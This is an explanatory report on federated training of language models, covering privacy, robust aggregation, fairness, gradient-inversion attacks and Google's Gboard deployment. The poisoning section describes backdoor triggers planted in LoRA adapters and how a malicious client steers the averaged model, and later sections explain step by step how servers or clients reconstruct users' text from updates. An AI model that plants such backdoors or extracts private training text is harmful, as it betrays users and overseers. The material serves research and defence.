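# Trustworthy federated learning for language models: how privacy, resistance to poisoning, uneven clients and fairness interact

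## Training a language model across many data holders, and the four things asked of it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a coordinating computer, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind because what people type is the best material for training a keyboard's word predictor, but it includes passwords and private messages. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, have added a second motive. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that public text will fall short of what such models need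 by 2028, while much of the remaining useful text is private and its owners cannot or will not share it.

A client is a party that holds data and takes part in the training. The server is the computer that coordinates the training. An update is what a client sends back to the server after training on its own data.

Keeping the raw text with its holders is not enough to make training trustworthy. Updates carry traces of the text they were computed from, and a client can send harmful updates. Clients' data also differ, sometimes greatly, and a model that does well on average may do badly for some of its users. Researchers therefore pursue four goals: privacy, resistance to poisoning, robustness to differences between clients, and fairness. A measure taken for one goal can undo another. To see why, one has to know what the server does with the updates.

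### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the procedure that McMahan and colleagues call federated averaging, or FedAvg, a round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes).
2. Each client trains the model on its own data. For one small batch of examples after another, it computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error, and takes a small step that way. It may go through its data once or several times.
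3. Each client returns its new weights or, equivalently, the difference between them and the weights it received.
4. The server averages what comes back, counting each client in proportion to its data. The average is the starting model for the next round.

If client k holds nₖ of the n examples and returns the weights wₖ, the last step for K clients is

w(new) = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

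Suppose three clients train a model with a single weight, currently 2.0. Client A holds 600 examples, B holds 300 and C holds 100. After local training, A's weight is 2.1, B's is 1.9 and C's is 3.0. The new weight is the average weighted by number of examples, 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.13. Equivalently, A sends an update of +0.1, B sends −0.1 and C sends +1.0, and their weighted average is +0.13. C has a tenth of the data but accounts for most of the change, because its update is ten times the size of the others. The result is the same whether C is a hospital with unusual patients or somebody trying to spoil the model.

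McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks works by training two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network. Every round therefore begins with the server sending all clients the same model. Because clients take repeated local steps before reporting back, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients report after every gradient.

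Ten years later, the round for language models looks much the same. Luo and colleagues tested their system by training GPT-2 Medium and Llama3-1B, both small by current standards, across university sites. Each client trains for a set number of steps or until a time limit, then returns the difference. Unlike the formula above, their server counts all clients equally, however much data they hold. In the three-client example, counting clients equally would move the weight by +0.33 instead of +0.13, so even the plain average involves a decision about how much each client's data should count.

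### Phones by the million, or a few institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) named the two main settings cross-device training, which runs on phones and similar devices, and cross-silo training, which runs on the computers of organisations such as hospitals. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021) describe how much they differ in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*. A cross-device population can exceed a million clients. Each is online only now and then, typically has no identifier, and may take part only once during training. A cross-silo group may have as few as two clients but more often has dozens or hundreds, and most of them take part in most rounds.

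Those differences matter for all four goals. If a hospital takes part in every round, the server can compare its latest update with its earlier ones, which is impossible for a phone that takes part only once. One malicious hospital among ten is a tenth of the total, whereas the malicious share of hundreds of millions of phones may be tiny. Random noise added for privacy shrinks when the server averages thousands of updates, but ten hospitals cannot supply that many.

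### Why clients train adapters

In pretraining, a language model learns from a vast general corpus to predict the next word. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller collection to fit it to a task or field. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that most clients lack the hardware to pretrain a large model, even jointly. Federated work on language models therefore consists mostly of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every weight tends to give the best results where resources allow, but it is still demanding because each client must compute, store and transmit changes to the entire model in every round.

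The usual solution is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed it for ordinary, centralised training in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 8. B starts at zero, so BA does too, and training starts from the pretrained model. The pair A and B is called a LoRA adapter.

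In GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model on which Hu and colleagues tested the method, a square matrix with 12,288 rows contains about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it contains 98,304. By adapting only some of the matrices, they cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, which McMahan and colleagues took as the ceiling for phone uploads in 2016, the larger file would take four days to send and the smaller one 35 seconds.

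Luo and colleagues call LoRA "by far" the most heavily studied method of its kind. In the federated version each client trains its own A and B and sends only those, and the server averages them. (Averaging the A's and the B's separately is not quite the same as averaging the products BA, an error that grows when clients differ.)

### Privacy

The first party to guard against is the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as possible from the messages it receives. In a simple word predictor, some weights have a non-zero gradient only if the client typed one particular word, so the server could tell from the update which words the client typed. In some cases an attacker can rebuild the training text itself. People who never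 see an update but receive the finished model are also a risk, because the model may have memorised some of the training text.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else. In the example, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples, giving 60 for A, −30 for B and 100 for C. The server needs only their sum, 130, which it divides by the 1,000 examples to get +0.13. Before sending anything, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds to its message and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 41, A and C on 25, and B and C on 90. Then A sends 60 + 41 + 25 = 126, B sends −30 − 41 + 90 = 19, and C sends 100 − 25 − 90 = −15. When the server adds the three messages, the secret numbers cancel and the total is 130. In the real protocol the numbers wrap around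 at a fixed size, like the hours on a clock, so that each message on its own looks completely random.

If C's phone loses its connection halfway, its secrets no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues have each client distribute encrypted pieces of its secrets beforehand, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. They also add a second mask so that this recovery step cannot expose the update of a client that was only slow. Their protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million numbers, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

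The sum can still give something away, and so can the model built from it. Differential privacy limits this second kind of leak. Its definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one contribution. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

Pr(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ

The chances of ending up with any given model are nearly the same whether or not the contribution was in the data, so nobody can infer much about the contribution from the model. A smaller ε protects more. At ε = 0.1, one contribution can make an outcome about 11 percent more likely. At ε = 1 it can make the outcome 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times as likely. The δ adds a small allowance to these limits. Researchers in this field usually measure privacy by ε, and also by staging attacks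 and counting how much text the attacker recovers.

The guarantee an ε gives depends on what counts as "one contribution", so an ε of 2 for single records is quite different from an ε of 2 for persons. Much early work protected single training examples. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) argued that this is too weak for text, since one person may supply thousands of examples and may type the same secret several times. The paper instead protected everything a person had contributed as a unit. Hospitals can also protect the whole institution's dataset, and person-level protection is awkward for them when a patient has records at two hospitals.

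Federated training achieves differential privacy by clipping updates and adding noise. Clipping limits the length ‖Δ‖ of each update Δ to at most S by replacing Δ with Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖). With S = 0.2, client C's update shrinks from +1.0 to +0.2, A's and B's stay the same, and the weighted average drops from +0.13 to +0.05. The server then adds enough random Gaussian noise to the average to hide any change a single client could have made within the limit. A higher limit distorts the updates less but requires more noise.

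Training on many users can offset much of the accuracy lost to privacy. On a public dataset with 763,430 users, McMahan and colleagues matched the accuracy of training without privacy at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, but they had to process about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, which took roughly 60 times the computation. The network was small and of a type no longer in use, so the accuracy result is dated, but private training still depends on having many users.

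The total noise also depends on who adds it. If clients trust the server, it can add noise once, to the average. If they do not, each client must add enough noise to hide its own update, and the total is far greater. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each client adds a little noise and the server sees only the sum.

### Resistance to poisoning

Poisoning is harm done through the training data or the updates. A client may tamper with its examples and then train honestly, or it may skip training and send an update of its own choosing. Poisoning can also be accidental, when a client's data are bad.

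A crude attack makes the model work badly for everyone, which people notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, and then it produces what the attacker wants. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a study of defences for adapters, sets out to counter attacks with triggers such as the nonsense word "BadMagic" placed anywhere in an instruction, the harmless-looking phrase "Current year: 2024" placed before it, or three triggers that must all be present. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. This rate is meaningful only alongside the model's performance on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to keep good.

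A small share of poisoned data may be enough for an attack to succeed. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that in federated fine-tuning, poisoned examples scattered among well-meaning clients pushed attack success above 85 percent while making up less than 10 percent of the data. Existing defences look for malicious clients, but that experiment had none.

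Plain averaging offers no protection against a client who sends arbitrary numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that only adds up the updates with fixed weights tolerates even one such client. ("Byzantine" is the distributed-computing term for a participant who may do anything.) In the three-client example, if C wants the shared weight to be −5 and can guess what A and B will send, it returns −68.3, which makes the weighted average exactly −5.

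Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed one such rule, the trimmed mean, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). For each weight in the model, the trimmed mean sorts the clients' values, discards the same fixed share from the top and the bottom, and averages the rest. If the values are −0.1, +0.1 and +1.0 and it discards one from each end, only A's +0.1 remains.

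Multi-Krum scores each update as a whole. If there are n clients, of whom at most f are malicious, an update's score is its average squared distance to the n − f nearest updates, including itself. The server averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With three clients and f = 1, A and B each score 0.02 and C scores 0.405. If m = 2, the server averages +0.1 and −0.1, so the weight doesn't change, and C's update has no influence under either rule.

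Engineers preferred Multi-Krum for years before anyone proved that it worked. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They bound the worst-case ratio between two quantities: the squared distance from the rule's output to the honest clients' average, and the spread among the honest clients. With ten clients, two of them malicious, no rule can guarantee a ratio below one third, and their bounds put Multi-Krum's between 1.3 and 4.4 if it keeps eight updates. The error that an attacker can cause therefore grows with the disagreement among honest clients. The guarantee of Yin and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it assumes that all clients draw their examples from one common distribution, which is not true of phones and hospitals.

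### Clients that differ, and two meanings of "robustness"

Clients write in different languages and about different things, and some have much more data, or much better data, than others. These differences are called heterogeneity, and they arise without an adversary. McMahan and colleagues treated heterogeneity as part of the definition of the problem, since one person's typing is never representative of the population.

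During the local steps, each client's model drifts toward the one that suits its own data, and the more steps it takes between averages, the further the clients' models move apart. Wang and colleagues' bound on this drift contains a term that grows with the square of the number of local steps, multiplied by a measure of how much the clients' gradients differ. So the repeated local steps that let FedAvg communicate less often also make it sensitive to heterogeneity. Researchers usually test this sensitivity by dividing a dataset among simulated clients evenly and then unevenly, for instance by topic or language, and comparing the resulting accuracy or the number of rounds needed.

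The literature uses "robustness" for two things. Jiang and colleagues' survey uses it for coping with heterogeneity, including differences in hardware and task. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) uses it for withstanding malicious clients. Wang and colleagues use it for both attacks and shifts in the data. The two goals can conflict, as they do for client C. Coping with heterogeneity means learning from C, while withstanding malicious clients may mean discarding C's update. This report uses "robustness to heterogeneity" for the first and "resistance to poisoning" for the second. The established term "robust aggregation" falls under resistance to poisoning.

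### Fairness, in three senses

Client fairness concerns how evenly the model performs across clients. It is usually measured by the accuracy for the worst-served client and the spread of accuracies across all clients. FedAvg does not aim for this, since it weights each client by its share of the data. One remedy is to minimize the error of the worst-served client instead of the average error. Milder versions give extra weight to clients with high error.

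Group fairness concerns people sorted by an attribute such as sex or race, regardless of which client holds their data. One criterion, demographic parity, requires the model to give favourable results at equal rates to each group. Another, equality of opportunity, requires equal rates among those who merit the favourable result. Unfairness is measured by the gap between groups. A model can treat clients equally and still be unfair to groups. For example, it might diagnose 80 percent of cases correctly at each of two hospitals, but at both be correct for 90 percent of men and only 70 percent of women.

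Social bias, which is particular to models that handle language, is a model's tendency to prefer or produce stereotypes about groups of people, such as treating nurses as women and engineers as men. A common test compares the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. This test would not detect a gap in diagnostic accuracy, and stereotypes would not appear in a table of accuracy by client, so anyone who calls a model fair needs to state which sense they mean.

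In all three senses, the problem is usually unintended. Some people supply little data or own no device that can take part, and the average is weighted toward those who supply more.

### An early statement of the conflict

Wang and colleagues briefly described in their 2021 guide how these goals conflict. A fairness constraint is meant to make the model work for clients whose data are far from the average. A robustness constraint, here meaning resistance to poisoning, keeps outlying data from affecting the result, and a privacy constraint keeps the model from retaining anything about outlying examples. All three apply to the same few clients but require treating them differently. If client C is a hospital with unusual patients, fairness requires the model to move towards 3.0, the trimmed mean discards C's update, and clipping cuts it to a fifth of its size.

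Wang and colleagues also noted that clipping and noise often help against backdoors but reduce accuracy unevenly, which makes the model less fair. The trimmed mean needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. It has to sort −0.1, +0.1 and +1.0, but the server holds only the total of 130. Privacy also keeps the operator from checking the training data for poison or for gaps in whom they cover. They presented the three-way conflict as an intuition about what can happen, supported by a few earlier results. They also thought the goals partly agree, since a model that still performs well when the population of clients changes is likely to serve unusual clients better.

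*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), a position paper on machine learning in general, argues that each goal requires the model to stay stable under a different set of changes. It argues that trade-offs are unavoidable where these requirements conflict, but that a causal model of the data can reduce them.

Wang and colleagues instead dropped the assumption that one model must serve everybody. With personalisation, each client adapts the shared model to its own data, in the simplest case by training it a little further before use. C could then have its 3.0 while A and B stay near 2.0. This would help an unusual hospital even if the server had discarded its update, but the hospital would be adapting a model that had learned nothing from its patients.

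## Recovering clients' text from the updates they send

Keeping raw text with the client protects it only if nobody can reconstruct it from the updates the client sends. Attempts to do this are called gradient inversion. In early versions, aimed mostly at images, the attacker makes up an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until that gradient matches the one the client sent. On text, this method mostly recovered scrambled pieces of short sentences, because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can.

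*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) showed that an honest-but-curious server can recover whole batches of text exactly. From the gradient of the test sentence "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night.", LAMP, a leading earlier attack, produced "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night", while DAGER recovered the sentence word for word. The server needs only one client's update and the model's weights, which it already has.

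### Why the gradient gives the words away

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a list of d numbers. This d is the model's hidden dimension. It is 768 in the basic version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. The first attention layer multiplies every embedding by a few weight matrices, one of which is the query projection W, with d rows and d columns. If Z is the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the b tokens in a batch, the layer computes Q = ZW, and the gradient of the loss L is

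∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · E, where E = ∂L/∂Q

The error matrix E has one row per token, which shows how the loss would change with each of that token's outputs. The server receives only the product ZᵀE, but every column of that product is a weighted sum of the embeddings in Z. The columns therefore lie in the span of those embeddings, which has at most b of the d dimensions.

If b is smaller than d and the rows of E are linearly independent, which Petrov and colleagues say holds in practice, the columns span that space, so the embedding of every token the client used lies in their span. A random vector has zero probability of lying there, just as a random point in a room has zero probability of lying exactly on a given plane. The server can therefore test each token in the vocabulary separately, which is called the span check.

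Suppose d = 3 and the client trained on two tokens, "fever" with embedding (1, 0, 1) and "cough" with (0, 1, 1). Let their rows in the error matrix be (2, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 3). The columns of the gradient are then

- 2 × fever + 1 × cough = (2, 1, 3)
- 1 × fever − 1 × cough = (1, −1, 0)
- −1 × fever + 3 × cough = (−1, 3, 2)

None of these is the embedding of a word, but in each of them the third number is the sum of the first two. That equation describes the plane through the embeddings of "fever" and "cough". "Fever" passes the test because 1 + 0 = 1, and "cough" passes too. "Invoice", with embedding (1, 1, 0), fails because 1 + 1 is not 0. If the client had also used "invoice", the three embeddings would have spanned all of three-dimensional space, and every word in the vocabulary would have passed.

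That is why b has to be smaller than d. A batch of 32 sentences with 20 tokens each has 640 tokens, below GPT-2's d of 768. A batch of 64 such sentences has 1,280 tokens, which is too many for GPT-2 but well within the limit for LLaMA-2 7B. Larger models leak more because they have a larger d.

The span check yields tokens, which the server must still assemble into sentences. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 are decoders, so their computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The server can therefore take a possible opening, append each available token in turn, run the result through the first layer, and keep the extensions that pass a span check against the second layer's gradient. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first check cut the candidates for an opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

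### What DAGER recovered

Petrov and colleagues attacked models that were learning to classify sentences, a task that gives an attacker less information than next-word prediction does. They compared the reconstructions with the original text using ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single tokens, and ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in adjacent pairs and so also falls when the order is wrong. The table shows average ROUGE-1 over 100 batches, in percent, for three collections of short texts.

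| Model and dataset | 32 sentences | 64 sentences | 128 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA (typically 4–9 words) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 (4–13 words) | 100.0 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes (10–27 words) | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, CoLA | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, SST-2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

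GPT-2's scores collapse at roughly its limit of 768 tokens, while LLaMA-2's token counts stay well below its limit. ROUGE-2 for LLaMA-2 stayed at 97.8 or higher, so the attack recovered the sentences with their words in order. A test on a fourth dataset, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, used GPT-2 and one text at a time, cut to 512 tokens. DAGER scored 100 and LAMP scored 10.1. The attack is slow but feasible. The LLaMA-2 run on batches of 128 Rotten Tomatoes sentences took 523 hours, or about five hours a batch.

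Text was harder to recover from BERT, an encoder whose computation at each position depends on the whole sentence. The server therefore cannot build sentences from left to right and has to search through combinations of tokens. It still recovered batches of one or two sentences almost perfectly, but with eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences ROUGE-1 was only 37.1.

### Local steps and long batches

These tests assume that the client sends the gradient of a single batch. In FedAvg the client takes many steps and sends the total change, but this hides very little. The inputs to the first attention layer stay the same while the client trains, so every gradient in the total has the same Zᵀ on the left, and so does their sum. In deeper layers this holds approximately, as long as the weights move only a little. With GPT-2 and 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, DAGER still scored 95.4 after the client had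 gone through its data ten times, and 96.0 after twenty. Raising the learning rate fivefold, which moves the weights further, reduced the ten-pass score to 84.2.

However, b now counts all the text the client trained on during the round, which was only 16 sentences in this test. A client with 600 messages of 20 tokens would train on 12,000 tokens, about three times the limit set by LLaMA-2 7B's hidden dimension. The client's protection therefore comes from the amount of data rather than the number of steps.

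It is less clear now than in 2024 how much protection this gives. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) drops the requirement that each token pass an exact test. Its attack uses the gradient's structure to rank likely tokens, composes candidate sentences with help from a language model, and then picks the small set of candidates whose combined gradients best match the observed one. Li and Li tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimension is also 4,096. For batches of 16 reviews, it scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, which credits tokens recovered in the right order, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. On Qwen3, at the same batch size, its scores across five languages ranged from 72.8 for French to 84.4 for Chinese. The recovered text is no longer exact, but even a garbled medical note may reveal the diagnosis.

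### Adapters

When clients train LoRA adapters, the server receives the gradients of the thin matrices A and B instead of the gradient of W. A is applied to the input first, so its gradient still has the tokens' embeddings as a factor. But that gradient spans at most r directions, where r is the adapter's rank, so the condition b < d becomes b < r. Petrov and colleagues chose r = 256 and scored about 95 on LLaMA-3.1 8B. They first had to train for three epochs, because B starts at zero and A's gradient contains too little information until B has grown.

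Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) object in *MineGrad* that adapter ranks usually lie between 1 and 64. At rank 8, DAGER cannot handle even one 20-token sentence, and at rank 64 it can handle three. Their attack avoids this limit by having the server send out a doctored model. The model's early layers pass embeddings through unchanged, and its adapter is set so that each column of the adapter's gradient comes mostly from the token at one chosen position. A rank-2 adapter then reveals two tokens per layer, and different layers reveal tokens at different positions. The attack requires a stronger attacker than an honest-but-curious server, and a client that can audit the model may detect it.

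Some other adapters leak text even to a server that follows the protocol. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks bottleneck adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model. When an adapter sits directly after the embedding layer, its inputs are the embeddings, so the server can test each token in the vocabulary against the adapter's gradient. The paper reports ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores above 99 for batches of up to 128, on models including Qwen2.5-7B. It also says the attack does not carry over directly to other kinds of adapter. Of the updates discussed here, an ordinary low-rank LoRA update is therefore the hardest for such a server to recover text from, although nobody has proved it safe.

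### Noise

DAGER's yes-or-no test rejects the true embeddings if the gradient contains any noise, because the noise pushes them slightly out of the space. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) minimises a distance instead. It starts from random embeddings, adjusts them until the values they produce in the first 15 layers lie as close as possible to the spaces given by the gradients, and then looks up the nearest real tokens. On decoders, it does this one token at a time, with 500 random starts for each.

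They tested the attack on Google's Gemma-3-4B with 16-token sequences, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the gradient. The table lists their ROUGE-1 scores beside results from noise tests of the two other attacks, both run on GPT-2 with single Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

| Noise σ | DAGER, GPT-2 | SOMP, GPT-2 | TIGER, Gemma, 1 sequence | TIGER, Gemma, 8 sequences |
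|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.00005 | 46.9 | 55.9 | 95.9 | 39.7 |
| 0.0001 | 20.7 | 26.7 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.0005 | 5.6 | 9.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.001 | not tested | not tested | 71.1 | 19.4 |

The GPT-2 and Gemma columns are not directly comparable, since the same σ can be large relative to one model's gradients and small relative to another's. A score near 20 may reflect little more than common words, since LAMP scored between about 10 and 27 without noise on a second model in the same study, even though it largely failed on that model.

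In Kalikman and colleagues' comparison, DAGER's score falls to zero at the smallest noise level. Petrov and colleagues had already adapted DAGER to noise by averaging distances over several layers, and the first column shows that this version recovers a good deal of text. The zeros probably come from running DAGER with its ordinary test, which would make TIGER's advantage look larger than it is. TIGER copes with rounding. When the gradients were stored in the 16-bit format BF16, its score for four sequences fell only from 99.1 to 94.5.

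The noise can also lower the model's accuracy. For GPT-2, Petrov and colleagues found that σ = 0.001 or more pushed accuracy on the sentiment task from above 87 percent to below 80, though DAGER already recovered almost nothing at half that level. Gemma's accuracy on four-option questions hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01, then fell towards chance by σ = 1. Kalikman and colleagues ran their attack only up to σ = 0.001, so nobody knows whether it works between 0.001 and 0.01, where Gemma remains accurate. For their adapters, Chen and colleagues found noise a better defence than deleting part of the gradient, but judged the damage to the model too great for real use.

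*TIGER* adds noise to the updates but does not clip them or state ε, so it overstates its results when it presents them as the first successful reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy. Li and Li say that their similar test is not an evaluation of differential privacy. These experiments show that a little noise does not stop a good attack, but they do not test the formal guarantee.

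### Averages over many clients

All the attacks so far start from one client's update. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the sum of the clients' updates. If ten clients each used 640 tokens, the sum would cover 6,400 tokens, too many for DAGER to recover on a 7B model. Petrov and colleagues recommend secure aggregation as one of the safeguards.

An attack from November 2026 works on the average itself, and the attacker is another client. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, start from the fact that every client receives the model before and after each round. With plain averaging and a known learning rate, the difference gives the average gradient, and the client can subtract its own share. The attack then repeats three steps:

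1. It proposes sentences from the tokens that left traces in the gradient.
2. It computes the gradient each sentence would have produced, and accepts the sentence only if that gradient is present in the average at a consistent strength for several of its tokens.
3. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences, so that fainter ones become visible.

In the main test, four clients each contributed 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens to the average, for a total of up to 2,048 tokens. The model was Pythia-160M, which has d = 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones.

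The attack gets past the old limit because, in the Pythia and GPT-J models, the attention and feed-forward layers of a block process the same input in parallel. The input to the first feed-forward layer therefore depends only on the token, and the attacker can compute it from the weights. That layer is also wider than d, and only the number of distinct tokens, 921 in this test, has to fit within its width. In most other models, such as GPT-2, the two layers run one after the other. A reduced version of the attack on GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences across all settings, of which 38 were correct, and it found nothing with eight clients of 64 sentences each.

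Averaging over more sentences still makes recovery harder. With 512 short sentences in the average, recovery on Pythia-160M fell to a little over 40 percent, and it approaches zero as the average grows further. The abstract's "100% precision" does not hold for longer text. When sentences could run to 96 tokens, a third of those the attack accepted were wrong.

Clipping left the count at 100 of 128 because it only multiplies an update by a constant, which doesn't change the directions in it. Recovery was also the same across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. Every tested level of Gaussian noise reduced it to zero, but TIGER overcame DAGER's old weakness, which is a reason not to rely on noise. The attack also failed when the server used the FedAdam rule, which rescales each number in the average before applying it, though Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed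 for that rule might succeed.

Secure aggregation would not have helped here, because it still gives the server the sum of the clients' updates, which is what this attack starts from. Text is probably too hard to recover from the summed updates of thousands of phones, but it may be recoverable when the sum covers only four hospitals.

### What keeping data local protects

Text that a client never trains on stays private, because the update does not depend on it. Keeping data local also avoids a central archive that somebody could copy years later. An attacker who wants the text has to capture the update and know the model's weights at that point in training.

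If a client trains a decoder on a few dozen sentences and sends the full gradient without noise, receiving that gradient is, according to Petrov and colleagues, "essentially equivalent to receiving the client data directly". Clients are harder to attack when they have more data, train a low-rank adapter or take part alongside many others, but designers usually choose these conditions for other reasons, and two of the three give less protection now than they did in 2024. Only added mechanisms give a guarantee, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy, both of which Google's keyboard has used.

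## Google's keyboard: from training on phones to training in trusted hardware

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for phones. Its small language models suggest the next word, correct typing errors and rank candidate words, and Google has developed federated training for them since 2017. At first, users' main protection was that their text stayed on the phone. This was not enough, as Suliman and Leith (2022) showed in *Two Models are Better than One* by recovering the words a user had typed, and largely their order, from updates to Gboard's next-word model.

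Google began clipping updates and adding noise in 2020, but without a meaningful formal privacy guarantee. In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta (2022) announced a Spanish next-word model with such a guarantee in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*. To their knowledge, it was the first production neural network trained directly on users' data to have one. The model had 1.3 million weights. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round, and a phone could take part at most once every 24 hours. The guarantee covered all the data on a phone as one unit.

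### Why taking part more often requires more noise

The usual proofs of strong privacy assume that the server draws clients uniformly at random. An attacker then cannot know whether a given person took part in a round, and this uncertainty reduces the noise needed. But phones connect only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, so Google could not guarantee a random draw.

Its solution was DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), an algorithm that does not require phones to be chosen at random. The model at any point depends on the sum of all updates so far, so the error in that sum matters more than the error in any single round. DP-FTRL therefore adds noise to one round's update and subtracts some of the same noise later.

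The version used for the Spanish model arranges the rounds in a tree. Four rounds give seven noisy sums: one for each round, one for rounds 1–2, one for rounds 3–4 and one for all four. To get the total after three rounds, the server adds the sum for rounds 1–2 to the sum for round 3, so the total contains two portions of noise instead of three. In a run of 2,000 rounds, no total contains more than ten portions.

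The drawback is that each phone's update now enters several sums. Suppose the clipping limit is 1. A phone that takes part only in round 1 can change three of the seven sums by up to 1 each. If it takes part again, some sums contain both of its updates and can change by up to 2. The noise has to hide all these changes together, so the amount needed depends on the sum of their squares.

| Rounds in which the phone takes part | Changes to the sums | Sum of squares | ρ if σ = 5 |
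|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 10 | 0.20 |

Participating in two rounds more than doubles the privacy loss, and the loss is greater when the rounds are close together because the two updates then share more sums. To reduce the loss to that of a single participation, the server would have to increase the noise by 63 percent for participation in rounds 1 and 3, and by 83 percent for rounds 1 and 2.

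The last column gives the privacy loss in Google's preferred measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Training satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for any two datasets that differ in one phone's data and for every α > 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two distributions of results is at most ρα. Rényi divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ρ is the sum of squares divided by 2σ². Values of ρ add up, so training two models on the same phones at ρ = 0.2 each gives a total of ρ = 0.4.

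A value of ρ can be converted into the more familiar ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

The Spanish model had ρ = 0.81. At Google's usual δ of 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives ε ≈ 9.4, a slight overestimate. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports 8.9 using more exact accounting. McMahan and Thakurta pointed out that the 2020 US census had used a weaker guarantee, with ρ = 2.63. An ε near 9 still permits a large leak in the worst case, though Xu and Zhang cite audits suggesting that real models leak less.

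### Every next-word model, and the cost of a small language

In 2023 Google made differential privacy a condition for launching any new Gboard language model trained on user data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, reported more than twenty such models, including all of Gboard's neural next-word predictors. They first trained each model on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training. They also lengthened the timer that keeps a phone from rejoining training too soon. In the first Spanish model, the timer was 24 hours and a phone could return after 313 rounds. With a 144-hour timer, the gap grew to 526 rounds and ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

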